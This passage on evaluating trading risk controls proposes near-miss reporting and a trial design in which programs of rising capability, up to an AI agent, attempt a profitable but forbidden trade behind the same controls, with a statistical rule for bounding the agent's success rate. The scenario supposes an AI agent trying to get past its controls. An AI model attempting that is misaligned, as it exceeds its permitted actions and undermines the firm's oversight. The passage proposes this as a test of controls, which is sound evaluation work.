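The most useful evidence would compare the same error under different checks. Citigroup's London and New York desks come close to this comparison because they used the same order system with different limits. Regulators could use near-miss reports to compare an error that one firm's limit blocked with similar errors at firms without that limit. Much larger losses at the unprotected firms would support the strong-checks explanation. If the losses were about the same, the programs' own limits or other traders' reactions probably did most to contain the errors.

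Near-miss reports would be more informative if they included the order's size, which check stopped it, and what the program would have done next. The program's next action matters because blocking a single mistyped order prevents one mistake, but may prevent a disaster if the program would have kept sending the same order every second.

Even complete reports about today's programs would not show how well the checks work against more capable programs. To test this, a firm could put a series of programs behind the same controls, from a fixed trading rule to its most capable AI agent, and give each a chance to make the same profitable but forbidden trade. If past failures were contained because the checks are strong, the controls should stop about the same share of attempts as the programs become more capable. If they were contained because the programs were simple, that share should fall.

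The firm could run many such trials at little expense. If an agent tried to get past the controls in 299 independent trials and never succeeded, the firm could be 95 percent confident that the agent's success rate was below 1 percent. It would have to count only trials in which the agent tried to get past the controls, because the others wouldn't test them. It would also have to repeat the trials whenever it changed the model, the controls or the agent's tools.
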